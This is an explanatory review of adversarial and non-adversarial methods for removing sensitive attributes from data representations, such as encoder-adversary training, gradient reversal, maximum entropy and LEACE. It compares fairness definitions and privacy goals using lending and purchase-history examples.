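# Removing sensitive attributes for fairness and for privacy: shared methods, different training objectives

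## Hiding a personal attribute for fairness and for privacy

Machine-learning researchers have developed methods that transform data about people so that one personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, becomes hard to infer while the rest of the data stays useful. Fairness researchers want decisions about loans, jobs or bail not to differ between groups, while privacy researchers want to stop recipients of the data from learning something the person would rather keep private. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) treated these as related problems and used one method for both, in which a second model tries to predict the characteristic from the transformed data.

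The literature calls the characteristic a protected, private or sensitive attribute. "Sensitive attribute", written S, covers all of these.

### A loan application and a purchase history

A lender that must not decide by sex cannot rely on deleting the sex column before training the model that predicts who will repay, because sex can often be worked out from the remaining columns. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. They call the information that reveals the deleted attribute "redundant encodings", more commonly known as proxies. For sex, these could be occupation, working hours or a first name. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, use the textbook case of redlining to make the same point. A lender that never records race can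 still discriminate by race if it uses the applicant's neighbourhood.

Lenders do remove sensitive attributes in practice. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had unusually good access to data from one such lender, a US online platform. The data covered about 80,000 personal loans and included every variable that the platform's risk model used. Neither race nor gender was among them. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much interest for their risk. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a gender-blind model on the same variables, and this model overestimated women's risk.

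Deleting a sensitive attribute can fail a lender when the remaining columns are weak proxies for it, as here, as well as when they are strong proxies, as in redlining. If the other columns had fully revealed sex, the model could have learned that women default less often than men with similar records. They revealed too little for that, so the model priced women partly as if they were men. Coots and colleagues show that adding sex back as an input corrects the error, but doing so would break US fair-lending law.

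A shopper might agree to share her purchase history with an advertising company but not want the company to know her age. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* and warn that deleting the age field is not enough, again because other fields correlate with it. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, measured how much a history reveals. They used the purchases of 4,248 US Amazon customers, who had also stated their ages in a survey. For each customer, they recorded which of 1,619 product categories the customer had ever bought from, marking each with a 1 and ignoring how often. Then they trained a fairly simple classifier to identify each age group.

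Berke and colleagues scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.868 for customers aged 55 and older, 0.808 for those aged 18 to 34, and 0.712 for those aged 35 to 54. The researchers call these scores lower bounds because Amazon has far more data and could use better models.

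Some purchases are predictable clues to a customer's age. Buying corrective eyeglasses raises the odds that a customer is 55 or older, and buying tampons lowers them. But for age, sex and race, Berke and colleagues found that many product categories each contribute a little to the prediction and few dominate. When they kept a random 15% of the categories and discarded the rest, the AUC for sex was still above 0.8. Removing the revealing categories by hand and sharing the rest therefore looks hopeless. Both fields instead train an encoder, a model that turns a person's whole record into a new version, called the representation, which they share in place of the record.

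### Three definitions of a fair decision

Write X for the input (the loan application or the purchase history), Z for the representation, Y for the true target (whether the applicant repays) and Ŷ for the prediction or decision. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant repays and Ŷ = 1 that the lender approves. An invented population of 1,000 applicants makes the definitions easier to check:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
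|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Positives (Y = 1) | 300 | 150 |
| Negatives (Y = 0) | 200 | 350 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |

The base rate is the share of a group with Y = 1. Most disagreements between fairness definitions arise because base rates differ between groups, as they do here.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

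The difference between the two sides is the parity gap. Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Under equalized odds, applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups (equal true-positive rates), and so do applicants who would default (equal false-positive rates). Equal opportunity requires only the first condition, the one for y = 1.

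Suppose the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups, so equalised odds holds. The lender then approves 240 + 20 = 260 people (52%) in group 0 and 120 + 35 = 155 (31%) in group 1, a parity gap of 21 percentage points. A lender with perfect foresight, who sets Ŷ = Y, also satisfies equalised odds, with a parity gap of 30 points.

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity forbids the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They also object that it permits some very bad decisions. The lender could approve 225 people in group 0, all of whom will repay, and 225 people drawn at random from group 1, of whom only about 68 will. Both groups have an approval rate of 45%, so demographic parity holds. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little training data on group 1 and cannot tell its good risks from its bad ones.

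Equalised odds also has a weakness, because it assumes that the labels Y are accurate. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of courts that want to predict who will commit another crime but have records only of who gets arrested, and police arrest some groups more readily. A predictor can match these records perfectly and reproduce their bias. McNamara and colleagues point out that where past decisions were biased, a definition that ignores Y may be better. The choice of definition therefore depends on a judgement about how far to trust the labels.

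### What someone can infer

All three definitions are about Ŷ, and none of them covers whether anybody can work out S, which is the shopper's only concern. Attribute inference means predicting a person's sensitive attribute from data, from a representation or from a model's output. An attacker is anyone who tries this after training is over, while the adversary is the model that does it during training. An attacker can use a stronger model than the adversary. Attribute obfuscation means changing data so that attribute inference becomes hard while the rest of the data stays useful.

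Plain accuracy is a poor measure of an attacker's success. Only 470 of the 4,248 customers in Berke and colleagues' sample were 55 or older, so an attacker who always answers "under 55" is right about 89% of the time (the majority share, or the proportion of customers in the largest group) without learning anything about any customer. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy within each group. The same attacker scores 100% on the younger customers and 0% on the older ones, which averages to 50%, the score expected from guessing, however unequal the two groups are.

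The other common yardstick comes from information theory. The entropy of S, written H(S), measures in bits how uncertain S is before one has seen anything. With two groups of equal size it is exactly 1 bit, one fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one has seen Z. The difference is the mutual information:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The mutual information between Z and S is zero when they are independent, in which case an attacker can learn nothing about S from Z. It equals the entropy H(S) when Z fully determines S.

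The population of 1,000 shows how the two measures compare. Suppose an attacker knows only Y about each person, and guesses group 0 for those who repay and group 1 for those who don't. The guess is right for 300 of the 500 people in group 0 and 350 of the 500 in group 1, a balanced accuracy of 65%. The conditional entropy H(S|Y) is about 0.933 bits, which leaves only 0.067 bits of mutual information. A leak that seems negligible in bits can therefore still let an attacker guess right about two times in three. Zhao and colleagues prefer a third measure, the inference advantage, which is closely related to balanced accuracy.

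### Who holds the data, and who holds the labels

For lending, McNamara and colleagues split the work between three parties. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, holds X and S, trains the encoder and passes on Z. A data user, such as a bank, combines Z with its own repayment records Y and makes the decisions. A regulator oversees the arrangement. The bureau is trusted and the bank is constrained, because the bank profits from accurate predictions and may not care whether they are fair. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) also allows for a data buyer who sets out to discriminate by S.

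The bank may well already know an applicant's sex, for example from a visit to the branch. This doesn't harm fairness as long as the bank's decisions don't differ by group. But the encoder's guarantee covers only decisions the bank makes from Z, so it no longer holds if the bank adds sex back from its own files.

In the shopper's case, the harm is that someone learns the attribute. Zhao and colleagues describe a data owner, who releases a processed version of the data, and a prediction vendor, who receives it together with the target labels. The attacker can be anyone who gets hold of the processed data, including the vendor, who might want to profile users for targeted advertising. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker has no other information about the person, which favours the defence, since a real advertising company would probably hold other files on the same shopper.

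The shopper also can't train the encoder alone, because her purchase history is linked to only one age, her own, and she can't tell from it which purchases are associated with that age. Training requires X and S together for many people. Berke and colleagues had such data because their volunteers filled in a survey. Zhao and colleagues assume the data owner has a full set of samples with S attached, which suits a company with many users better than an individual shopper.

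Both fields need records labelled with S to train an encoder that removes S. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Generative Adversarial Representations under Fairness and Censoring Constraints* that S shapes the encoder through training even if the encoder never takes S as an input. A new applicant or shopper therefore doesn't need to state their sex or age. Anyone checking the result needs labels again, because they can't compare approval rates between groups or score an attacker's guesses without knowing who belongs to which group.

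The labels are often hard to obtain. According to Coots and colleagues, US law bars lenders from collecting them, so the platform in their audit estimated gender from first names and race from surnames and addresses. Canada and EU countries let lenders collect gender but not use it as a feature in the models behind individual lending decisions, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, from a July 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, lets providers of high-risk AI systems exceptionally process special categories of personal data where detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it. Other providers and deployers may do so on narrower grounds. Both groups must meet conditions that include keeping the data from other parties and deleting it afterwards. The EU's data protection law lists the special categories in *Article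 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*. They include racial or ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, so labels for those two fall under the ordinary data protection rules.

### Why differential privacy is a different goal

Readers who know one formal definition of privacy probably know differential privacy, and it protects something else. It applies to a computation on a dataset, such as training a model or publishing a statistic, and it requires the result to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Formally, a randomised computation M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs E,

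P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E)

When ε is small, differential privacy makes it hard to tell from the output whether a given person's record was in the dataset. *Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2018) compares this to fairness, in that differential privacy hides who the individuals are and fairness hides the protected attribute. The parallel holds only loosely, and it does not hold for the shopper's problem.

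If Berke and colleagues had trained their age classifier with differential privacy, an outsider could not tell whether a particular customer was among the 4,248. But the classifier could still contain the pattern that people who buy eyeglasses tend to be older, because that pattern does not depend on any one record. An advertiser could apply it to the shopper's list, which would reveal her age even if she had never taken part in the study.

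Conversely, an encoder could remove every trace of age from a purchase history but leave the rest so distinctive that a recipient can tell whose it is. Liao and colleagues say that hiding an attribute generally does not give guarantees as strong as differential privacy does.

Local differential privacy adds noise to each person's record before they share it. Enough noise hides age, but it also hides nearly everything else. Zhao and colleagues used census records and photographs of faces to compare this method with differentially private model training and with encoders trained against an adversary. The noise either hid the information the vendor needed along with the sensitive attribute, or was too weak to hide either. The encoders gave a better balance between hiding the attribute and keeping the useful information, which is hardly surprising because neither differentially private method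 is designed to hide a specific attribute.

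## The shared training procedure

Edwards and Storkey used the same method for fairness and privacy. They trained an encoder and an adversary in turn, with the encoder learning to make the adversary's predictions fail. For fairness, they predicted income and hospital readmission while keeping the parity gap small. For privacy, they removed text from photographs of faces, much as a hospital might want to remove a doctor's annotations from an X-ray.

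### One loss for both jobs

Their system has up to four neural networks. The encoder turns X into Z, a decoder rebuilds X from Z, a task predictor estimates Y from Z, and the adversary estimates S from Z. One loss ties them together:

L = αC(X, Z) + βD(S, Z) + γE(Y, Z)

C is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between X and the decoder's version of it. E is the task predictor's log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the true answer. A perfect predictor has a log-loss of 0. D stands for the dependence between Z and S and is the negative of the adversary's log-loss.

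If the adversary assigns probability 0.9 to each person's true group, D = log 0.9, or about −0.11, and if it assigns only 0.5, D = log 0.5, or about −0.69. D falls as the adversary gets worse, so minimising L pushes the encoder towards representations from which the adversary can infer little about the group.

The weights α, β and γ adapt the loss to the job:

| | Fair classification | Removing text from photographs |
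|---|---|---|
| S | Sex or race | Whether the image contains text |
| Z | A hidden layer of the network | The cleaned image itself |
| α (reconstruction) | Optional; 0.05 in the experiments | 1 |
| β (dependence on S) | Random values from 0 to 50 | 10 |
| γ (prediction of Y) | Random values from 0 to 10 | 0 |

The photographs come with no prediction task, so there is no Y and the last term drops out. In fair classification, α can be zero if nobody will reuse the representation for another task. A credit bureau that doesn't know what its clients will want to predict has a reason to keep α above zero. Only E involves Y, so records with no known outcome can still help train the rest of the system.

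### One round of training

Write φ for the adversary's parameters and θ for those of the other networks. The goal is

min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ)

For the lender, a round goes like this:

1. Draw a small random batch of applicants with known X, S and Y. Compute Z, the reconstruction, the prediction Ŷ and the adversary's guess at S.
2. Hold θ fixed and move the adversary's parameters uphill on L, with step size η: φ ← φ + η∇φL.
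3. Draw a new batch, hold φ fixed and move the other parameters downhill: θ ← θ − η∇θL.
4. Repeat until the time runs out.

(The pseudocode in the paper swaps θ and φ on the left of the two arrows.)

The adversary's parameters appear only in D, so the uphill step is ordinary training of a classifier for S. In the downhill step, the gradient of D passes back through the adversary into the encoder and shows which small changes to Z would make the adversary's predictions worse. After training, the encoder is kept and the adversary is no longer needed.

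Zhao and colleagues prove what this game amounts to if the adversary is as good as any model could be. Its log-loss, measured in bits, then equals the conditional entropy H(S|Z), which gives

D = −H(S|Z) = I(S;Z) − H(S)

The encoder cannot change H(S), so lowering D is the same as lowering the mutual information between Z and S. With a weaker adversary, D understates the mutual information, and the encoder can lower D without removing any information about S that a better model would find.

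### How the training goes wrong

If the dependence term were the only term, the encoder could minimize it by giving every applicant the same Z. Neither the adversary nor the lender could then learn anything about an applicant from Z. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a first-mover advantage, because the encoder produces Z before the adversary receives it. The reconstruction and prediction terms penalize a constant Z, but it can still be the best solution if β is large enough.

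Keeping the encoder and adversary evenly matched is also difficult in practice. Edwards and Storkey report that the encoder gets weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too bad. The weak gradients come from the log-loss. Its gradient with respect to the adversary's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the adversary gives to the true group. At p = 0.6 the gradient is 0.4, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01, so the encoder gets the weakest training signal when Z leaks the most about S. An adversary that is barely better than chance produces larger gradients, but they steer the encoder away from whatever that adversary relies on, which may have little to do with how Z encodes S.

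Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the adversary's update when the adversary's accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and skipping the encoder's update when that accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes helped. They call the whole alternating scheme a heuristic and do not prove that it converges.

Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, explains why a proof is hard to get. Hamm approached the game from the privacy side, with an encoder (the "filter") that anyone could train on public data and a user could then apply to her own records. This gets round the problem that a shopper has only one age to learn from. The objective is

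min over the filter of [max over attackers of −(attacker's loss) + ρ · min over analysts of (analyst's loss)]

The analyst's loss can be a reconstruction error or the log-loss on a target Y, so the second term has the same role as C or E. The parameter ρ sets how much usefulness counts relative to privacy.

Games of this kind are comparatively easy to solve when the objective is convex in the minimiser's parameters and concave in the maximiser's. Hamm shows that the privacy term doesn't have this shape even for a linear filter, a linear attacker and a well-behaved loss. It is concave in both sets of parameters, so the filter has to minimise a concave function. The alternating steps also rely on Danskin's theorem, which lets the encoder treat the adversary as fixed when computing its gradient, provided the adversary is already at its unique best response. This condition usually fails when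 the adversary has taken only one step since the encoder's last update.

Hamm gives one exception. If the filter is linear and both the attacker and the analyst use least-squares regression, the inner problems have exact solutions, and an eigenvalue calculation gives the best filter without alternation.

### Census records, hospital patients and faces

Edwards and Storkey tested the fairness version on two public datasets. Adult holds census data on 45,222 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and S is the person's sex. Diabetes covers about 100,000 US hospital records. The task is to predict readmission, and S is whether the patient is Caucasian.

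The rival was learned fair representations, a 2013 method by Zemel and colleagues that assigns people to clusters so that the cluster says little about S. Edwards and Storkey ran both methods with 100 random settings each and scored the results by

accuracy − t × parity gap

for values of t between 0 and 3. At t = 1, a point of parity gap costs as much as a point of accuracy. They picked the best setting for each t on validation data and repeated everything on five random splits.

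On Adult, the adversarial method scored higher at every t, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of t. On Diabetes, the difference was significant up to about t = 2. Raising β relative to γ lowered the parity gap on Adult roughly linearly, until further increases had little effect. These results are decent evidence that the adversary helps with demographic parity, but they provide little evidence about privacy, because the scores contain only accuracy and the parity gap, and no new attacker was trained to recover sex or race from Z.

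The image experiment used 10,168 photographs of faces, which were reduced to 100 × 80 pixels in greyscale. Half of the training images had text printed at a random place. No training photograph appeared both with and without text, and the system learned only from a label indicating whether each image had any. Both versions were available for 200 validation images, used to choose the settings, and for 49 test images.

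The network worked on patches of 5 × 5 pixels. A pretrained classifier estimated the probability that a patch contained text. Below 0.7, the system copied the patch unchanged, and above 0.7, a small autoencoder redrew it. The adversary then evaluated the whole image. Edwards and Storkey show sample images but give no numerical measure of error. In the samples, the text is gone and the faces look plausible, although zooming in reveals flaws.

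Removing text from pictures was an easy test because text covers a small, separate part of the picture, and the copying rule leaves the rest unchanged. Sex affects nearly every part of a face, and Edwards and Storkey leave its removal to future work as the more challenging problem.

### The common root in domain adaptation

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea of training against an adversary to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, but their direct inspiration was a 2015 paper by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* is about domain adaptation, not fairness or privacy. In domain adaptation, a model has labelled examples from one source and must work on data from another. For example, a company might have film reviews labelled as positive or negative and want to classify unlabelled book reviews.

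The theory they built on, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, bounds the error on the new domain. Apart from sampling terms, the bound adds up the error on the old domain, the distance between the two domains, and the error of the best single classifier for both. The distance, called the H-divergence, depends on how well some class H of classifiers can tell the domains apart. If S says which domain an example comes from,

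d_H = 2 · max over h in H of |P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 0) − P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1)|

An encoder that makes the representations of film and book reviews indistinguishable reduces the distance between the two domains, and training an adversary to predict the domain is a practical way to estimate that distance.

With sex in place of the domain, the same formula applies to both fairness and privacy. Half of d_H is the inference advantage that Zhao and colleagues use to measure privacy. Edwards and Storkey prove that it is also an upper bound on the parity gap. A lender's approval rule is one way to guess S from Z, so its gap between groups cannot exceed the largest gap that any rule in H can produce. This bound holds only if H includes the lender's rule. Ganin and colleagues make a similar point about domain adaptation, where the adversary must be at least as flexible as the task predictor.

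In domain adaptation, the adversary is only a means to better predictions. It does no harm in itself if somebody can still tell a film review from a book review, although a leftover trace of S reduces accuracy somewhat. In a privacy application, removing S is the goal, so a leftover trace means the method has failed.

Domain adaptation also supplied the most convenient way to run the game. Alternating between the two sides takes extra code, and Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, avoided it with a gradient reversal layer between encoder and adversary. On the forward pass the layer does nothing. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ. Write L_Y for the task predictor's log-loss and L_S for the adversary's. Ordinary training software, which only ever minimises, then gives the encoder the update

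θ ← θ − η(∇θL_Y − λ∇θL_S)

while the adversary, on the other side of the layer, takes a normal step to reduce L_S. All the networks move at once. In the 2015 version the layer multiplies by −1 and λ sits in the loss instead, which scales down the adversary's steps too when λ is small.

Gradient reversal changes how the training updates are computed, but not the objective. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, notes that the method optimises the true minimax objective and so remains vulnerable to vanishing gradients. Edwards and Storkey encountered the same problem when their adversary became too good.

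### Aiming for a uniform guess

All the versions so far reward the encoder for lowering the probability that the adversary assigns to the true group. Roy and Boddeti argue in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* that this is the wrong target. Suppose S has three age bands and a person belongs to the first. One adversary assigns the bands probabilities of 33%, 17% and 50%, and another assigns 33% to each. The encoder's penalty is the same because both assign 33% to the true band, even though only the uneven prediction carries information about the person.

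The problem is starker with two groups. The encoder does best when the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 1% every time, but anyone who reverses those answers will almost always identify the group correctly. The adversary would learn to do this in later rounds, and the encoder would then have to change its encoding again.

Roy and Boddeti therefore penalise the distance between the adversary's answer q and a uniform guess over the m groups:

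KL(q ‖ uniform) = log m − H(q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it maximises the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which is why the method is called maximum-entropy training. The adversary still learns from the true S, but the encoder's step no longer needs it, so the encoder can also train on records where S is unknown.

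If the adversary were perfect, switching to the maximum-entropy penalty would not change the goal. The adversary would output the true probability of each group given Z, and both penalties would equal −H(S|Z) up to a constant. Any benefit from maximum entropy therefore comes during training, while the adversary is still imperfect. When groups differ in size, the maximum-entropy penalty also stays above zero even if the adversary learns nothing from Z. In the sample of Amazon customers, 89% were under 55, so such an adversary should assign 89% to that group and 11% to the other, which leaves a penalty of about 0.5 bits.

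To study how training proceeds, Roy and Boddeti shrank each network to a single weight. With the task predictor's weight held at zero, the original game cycled around the solution, while the maximum-entropy version converged to it. Both versions converged with a different form of adversary, so the cycling isn't inevitable. They also trained encoders on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with identity as Y and lighting as S. Both methods identified the person 89% of the time. An attacker trained afterwards recovered the lighting in 57% of cases with the original penalty and 40% with maximum entropy.

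Zhao and colleagues' tests on census records and faces included Hamm's filter, maximum entropy and gradient reversal, with the same network for each and ten runs per experiment. All three hid the attribute well, but with a large weight on hiding it, Hamm's filter and maximum entropy lost a lot of task accuracy. Maximum-entropy training could also become unstable, while gradient reversal was often more stable. A convergence result for a model with three weights evidently doesn't establish how a full network will behave.

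A uniform guess is also a strange target when S has many values. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) uses CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. The category was Y and the class was S, so the system should recognise a tree without revealing whether it is an oak or a maple. A uniform guess over all 100 classes would give an image of an oak the same probability of being a rocket as of being a maple, so a representation that allowed only this guess could not identify trees.

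Focal entropy splits the classes into a few that resemble the image (five for CIFAR-100) and the rest. The paper's formula for the target puts 95% of the probability on the five similar classes, although its text describes an equal split between the two sets. Training uses a simpler version, which only requires equal probabilities within each set. The encoder also has a second output that absorbs the private information and is discarded after training.

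Replacing ordinary entropy with focal entropy raised accuracy on the category from 70% to 82%, while the attacker's accuracy on the class stayed at 16%. That is about as low as it could go, because an attacker who learns the category 82% of the time and guesses among its five classes is right in roughly 16% of cases. On photographs of celebrities, with identity as S, focal entropy cut the attacker's accuracy from 6.1% to under 1% without hurting performance on the task. An attribute with two values, such as sex in most fairness datasets, has no useful split into similar and dissimilar groups, so the method falls back to ordinary maximum entropy.

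### Removing group differences without an adversary

A kernel distance penalty, usually the maximum mean discrepancy, avoids the game altogether. It computes a large set of features ψ(Z), compares their averages in the two groups and penalises the difference:

‖average of ψ(Z) in group 0 − average of ψ(Z) in group 1‖²

The kernel is a function that lets us calculate this distance without listing the features. With a suitable kernel, the distance is zero only if Z has the same distribution in both groups. This method requires no second model, but someone has to choose the kernel in advance, while an adversary can adapt to whatever the encoder leaves behind. Domain adaptation researchers used kernel penalties before the adversarial version appeared, and the variational fair autoencoder brought one to fairness. Edwards and Storkey thought it was unclear when to prefer each approach. Roy and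 Boddeti's face comparison includes a network with a kernel penalty, which identified 82% of people, compared with 89% for the two adversarial methods. They give no lighting figure for that network, so the comparison doesn't show whether it removed more lighting information in exchange for the lower accuracy.

If only linear predictors matter, there is an exact solution. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor of S can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average Z is the same in every group. Their method takes an existing representation and equalises the averages with the smallest possible change:

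1. Rescale Z so that it varies equally in all directions and the directions are uncorrelated.
2. Find the direction along which the group averages differ (a single one, if S has two values) and remove it.
3. Undo the rescaling.

This method needs only averages and covariances, with no gradient steps. Belrose and colleagues tried it on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors, with profession as Y and gender as S. Afterward, linear classifiers could not predict gender better than chance. Erasing gender took about a hundredth of the time that it took with RLACE, an earlier method that trains against a linear adversary. The accuracy of the profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158,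 reversing most of the fairness gain.

Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose Z is 0 for everyone in group 0, and −1 for half of group 1 and +1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so the linear guarantee holds, but squaring Z reveals every person's group. Even a lender that approves everyone with Z above 0.5 approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1, because the guarantee covers only average scores, not the decisions made by applying a cut-off.

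Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure used kernels, but an eraser built for one kernel did not work well against other kernels. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can stop nonlinear attackers in general without badly damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

Linear erasure can also miss linear leaks, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the invented lending population, 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay. Suppose a score computed from Z averages 10 points higher for people who repay than for people who don't, in both groups. The difference in repayment rates alone then puts group 0's average 3 points above group 1's. Erasure has to cancel those 3 points, and if the 10-point difference remains, it can only do this by lowering group 0's scores relative to group 1's. Among people who repay, group 0 then averages 3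 points lower, and an attacker who knows Y can use that gap to guess S. The paper proves that some linear leak of this kind must remain whenever Y and S are associated and Z still predicts Y linearly.

He and colleagues also found this problem in practice. In 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, Y was a collapsed lung and S was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The release had looked safe because an attacker who saw only the representation did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis. They propose equalising the average representations of patients with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis group. The overall averages then still differ, because the diagnosis helps predict who has a tube.

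## Fairness losses and what the adversary is shown

The encoder learns to remove only the information that the adversary can use to predict the sensitive attribute S, so the adversary's input determines which definition of fairness the training enforces. For demographic parity, the adversary predicts S from the representation Z or from the prediction Ŷ. For equalised odds, it also receives the true target Y. For equal opportunity, it receives only the cases with Y = 1.

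In the population of 1,000, the lender that predicts every outcome correctly (Ŷ = Y) has a parity gap of 0.30 and an equalised-odds gap of 0. An adversary that receives only Ŷ can predict an applicant's group better than chance, because approved applicants are twice as likely to come from group 0 as from group 1. If the adversary also receives Y, Ŷ adds no information about group, so the loss does not penalise the lender's predictions.

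| Definition | What the adversary receives | What an ideal adversary's log-loss penalises | Gap for Ŷ = Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ or Z | I(S;Ŷ) or I(S;Z) | 0.30 |
| Equalised odds | Ŷ or Z, plus Y | I(S;Ŷ\|Y) or I(S;Z\|Y) | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ or Z, only where Y = 1 | The same dependence among people with Y = 1 | 0 |

The conditional mutual information I(S;Ŷ|Y) = H(S|Y) − H(S|Ŷ,Y) measures how much Ŷ reduces the uncertainty about S for someone who already knows Y. With perfect prediction (Ŷ = Y), both terms are 0.933 bits, so I(S;Ŷ|Y) is zero. I(S;Ŷ), which ignores Y, is 0.067 bits.

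The choice matters a good deal on real data. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained representations to satisfy either condition. For the tabular data they used a method without an adversary, fair normalising flows. Their results for two census datasets include these gaps:

| | Adult: parity gap | Adult: odds gap | Dutch census: parity gap | Dutch census: odds gap |
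|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Z independent of S | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Z independent of S given Y | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

On the Dutch data, the ordinary model had almost equal error rates across the two groups, and enforcing parity drove them far apart. When base rates differ, a model that must approve both groups at the same rate has to make different mistakes in each. The odds condition does not always work either. On a dataset about crime in US communities, it raised the odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

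Parikh and colleagues also show that changes in the population can affect the two conditions differently. If repayment becomes more common in one group but repayers and defaulters otherwise look the same as before, a representation that satisfied the odds condition still does, but one that satisfied parity may not, because the mix of repayers and defaulters in that group has changed.

### Scoring the adversary within each group

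Madras and colleagues replaced the log-loss with an objective that matches the fairness gaps directly. Let h(Z), between 0 and 1, be the adversary's guess at S. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises and the encoder minimises

L_DP = 1 − (average of |h(Z) − S| in group 0) − (average of |h(Z) − S| in group 1)

When h gives yes-or-no answers, this is the accuracy in group 0 plus the accuracy in group 1, minus 1. It equals 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect adversary, however unequal the groups are in size. An adversary given only Y correctly classifies 60% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, so it scores 0.30, the same as the parity gap of the perfect predictor.

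Their guarantee is essentially the bound that Edwards and Storkey proved, restated in terms of the adversary's score. If a bank approves group 0 more often, an adversary can guess group 0 for everyone the bank approves and group 1 for everyone else, and its score is exactly the bank's parity gap. So no rule that uses only Z can have a parity gap larger than the best possible adversary's score.

For equalised odds, the objective is 2 minus four such averages, one for each combination of group and outcome. It bounds the gap in false-positive rates plus the gap in false-negative rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the terms for one outcome; Madras and colleagues use Y = 0, which they treat as the advantaged outcome. All these bounds hold only for the best possible adversary, so a trained network that falls short of it understates how unfair a bank could be.

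The paper illustrates a problem with log-loss using an example in which 95% of people belong to group 0 and Z is a single bit. Z equals 1 for 40% of group 1 and about 3% of group 0. Even among people with Z = 1, group 0 is more likely, so an adversary trained with log-loss always predicts group 0 and reveals no gap. Predicting group 1 whenever Z = 1 would reveal a gap of 0.368. The example slightly overstates the problem, because the encoder trains against the adversary's probabilities, which do differ between the two values of Z. But the penalty would still be small, because Z carries less than 0.05 bits of information about S.

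On Adult, the objective designed for each fairness definition tended to give the best accuracy when the fairness gap had to be small. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

### Reusing the representation for new tasks

Madras and colleagues then tested whether a fair representation stays fair when somebody uses it to predict something else. They used the Heritage Health dataset, which contains insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients. Y was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death from existing illnesses, was above zero, and S was whether the patient was over or under 70. They trained the encoder with a decoder and an equalised-odds adversary, then froze it. They then trained classifiers on Z, with no fairness term, to predict the ten most common categories of insurance claim.

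The gaps below are averages of their results for the ten tasks. The last column shows how accurately a new network predicts the age group from Z after being trained to do so. Always predicting the larger group would be about 74% accurate.

| What the classifiers used | Average odds gap | Accuracy for age group |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.261 | – |
| Representation trained without fairness | 0.244 | 78.7% |
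| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on Ŷ | 0.232 | 78.4% |
| Representation trained against an adversary given Ŷ and Y | 0.249 | about 79% |
| Representation trained against an adversary given Z and Y | 0.158 | 76.1% |

Training with the adversary that had access to Z gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks, with only a small further loss of accuracy. The paper's text gives an average improvement over the original data of about 20%, but the figures for the individual tasks average about 40%. The two methods that penalised only Ŷ did little better than no fairness training.

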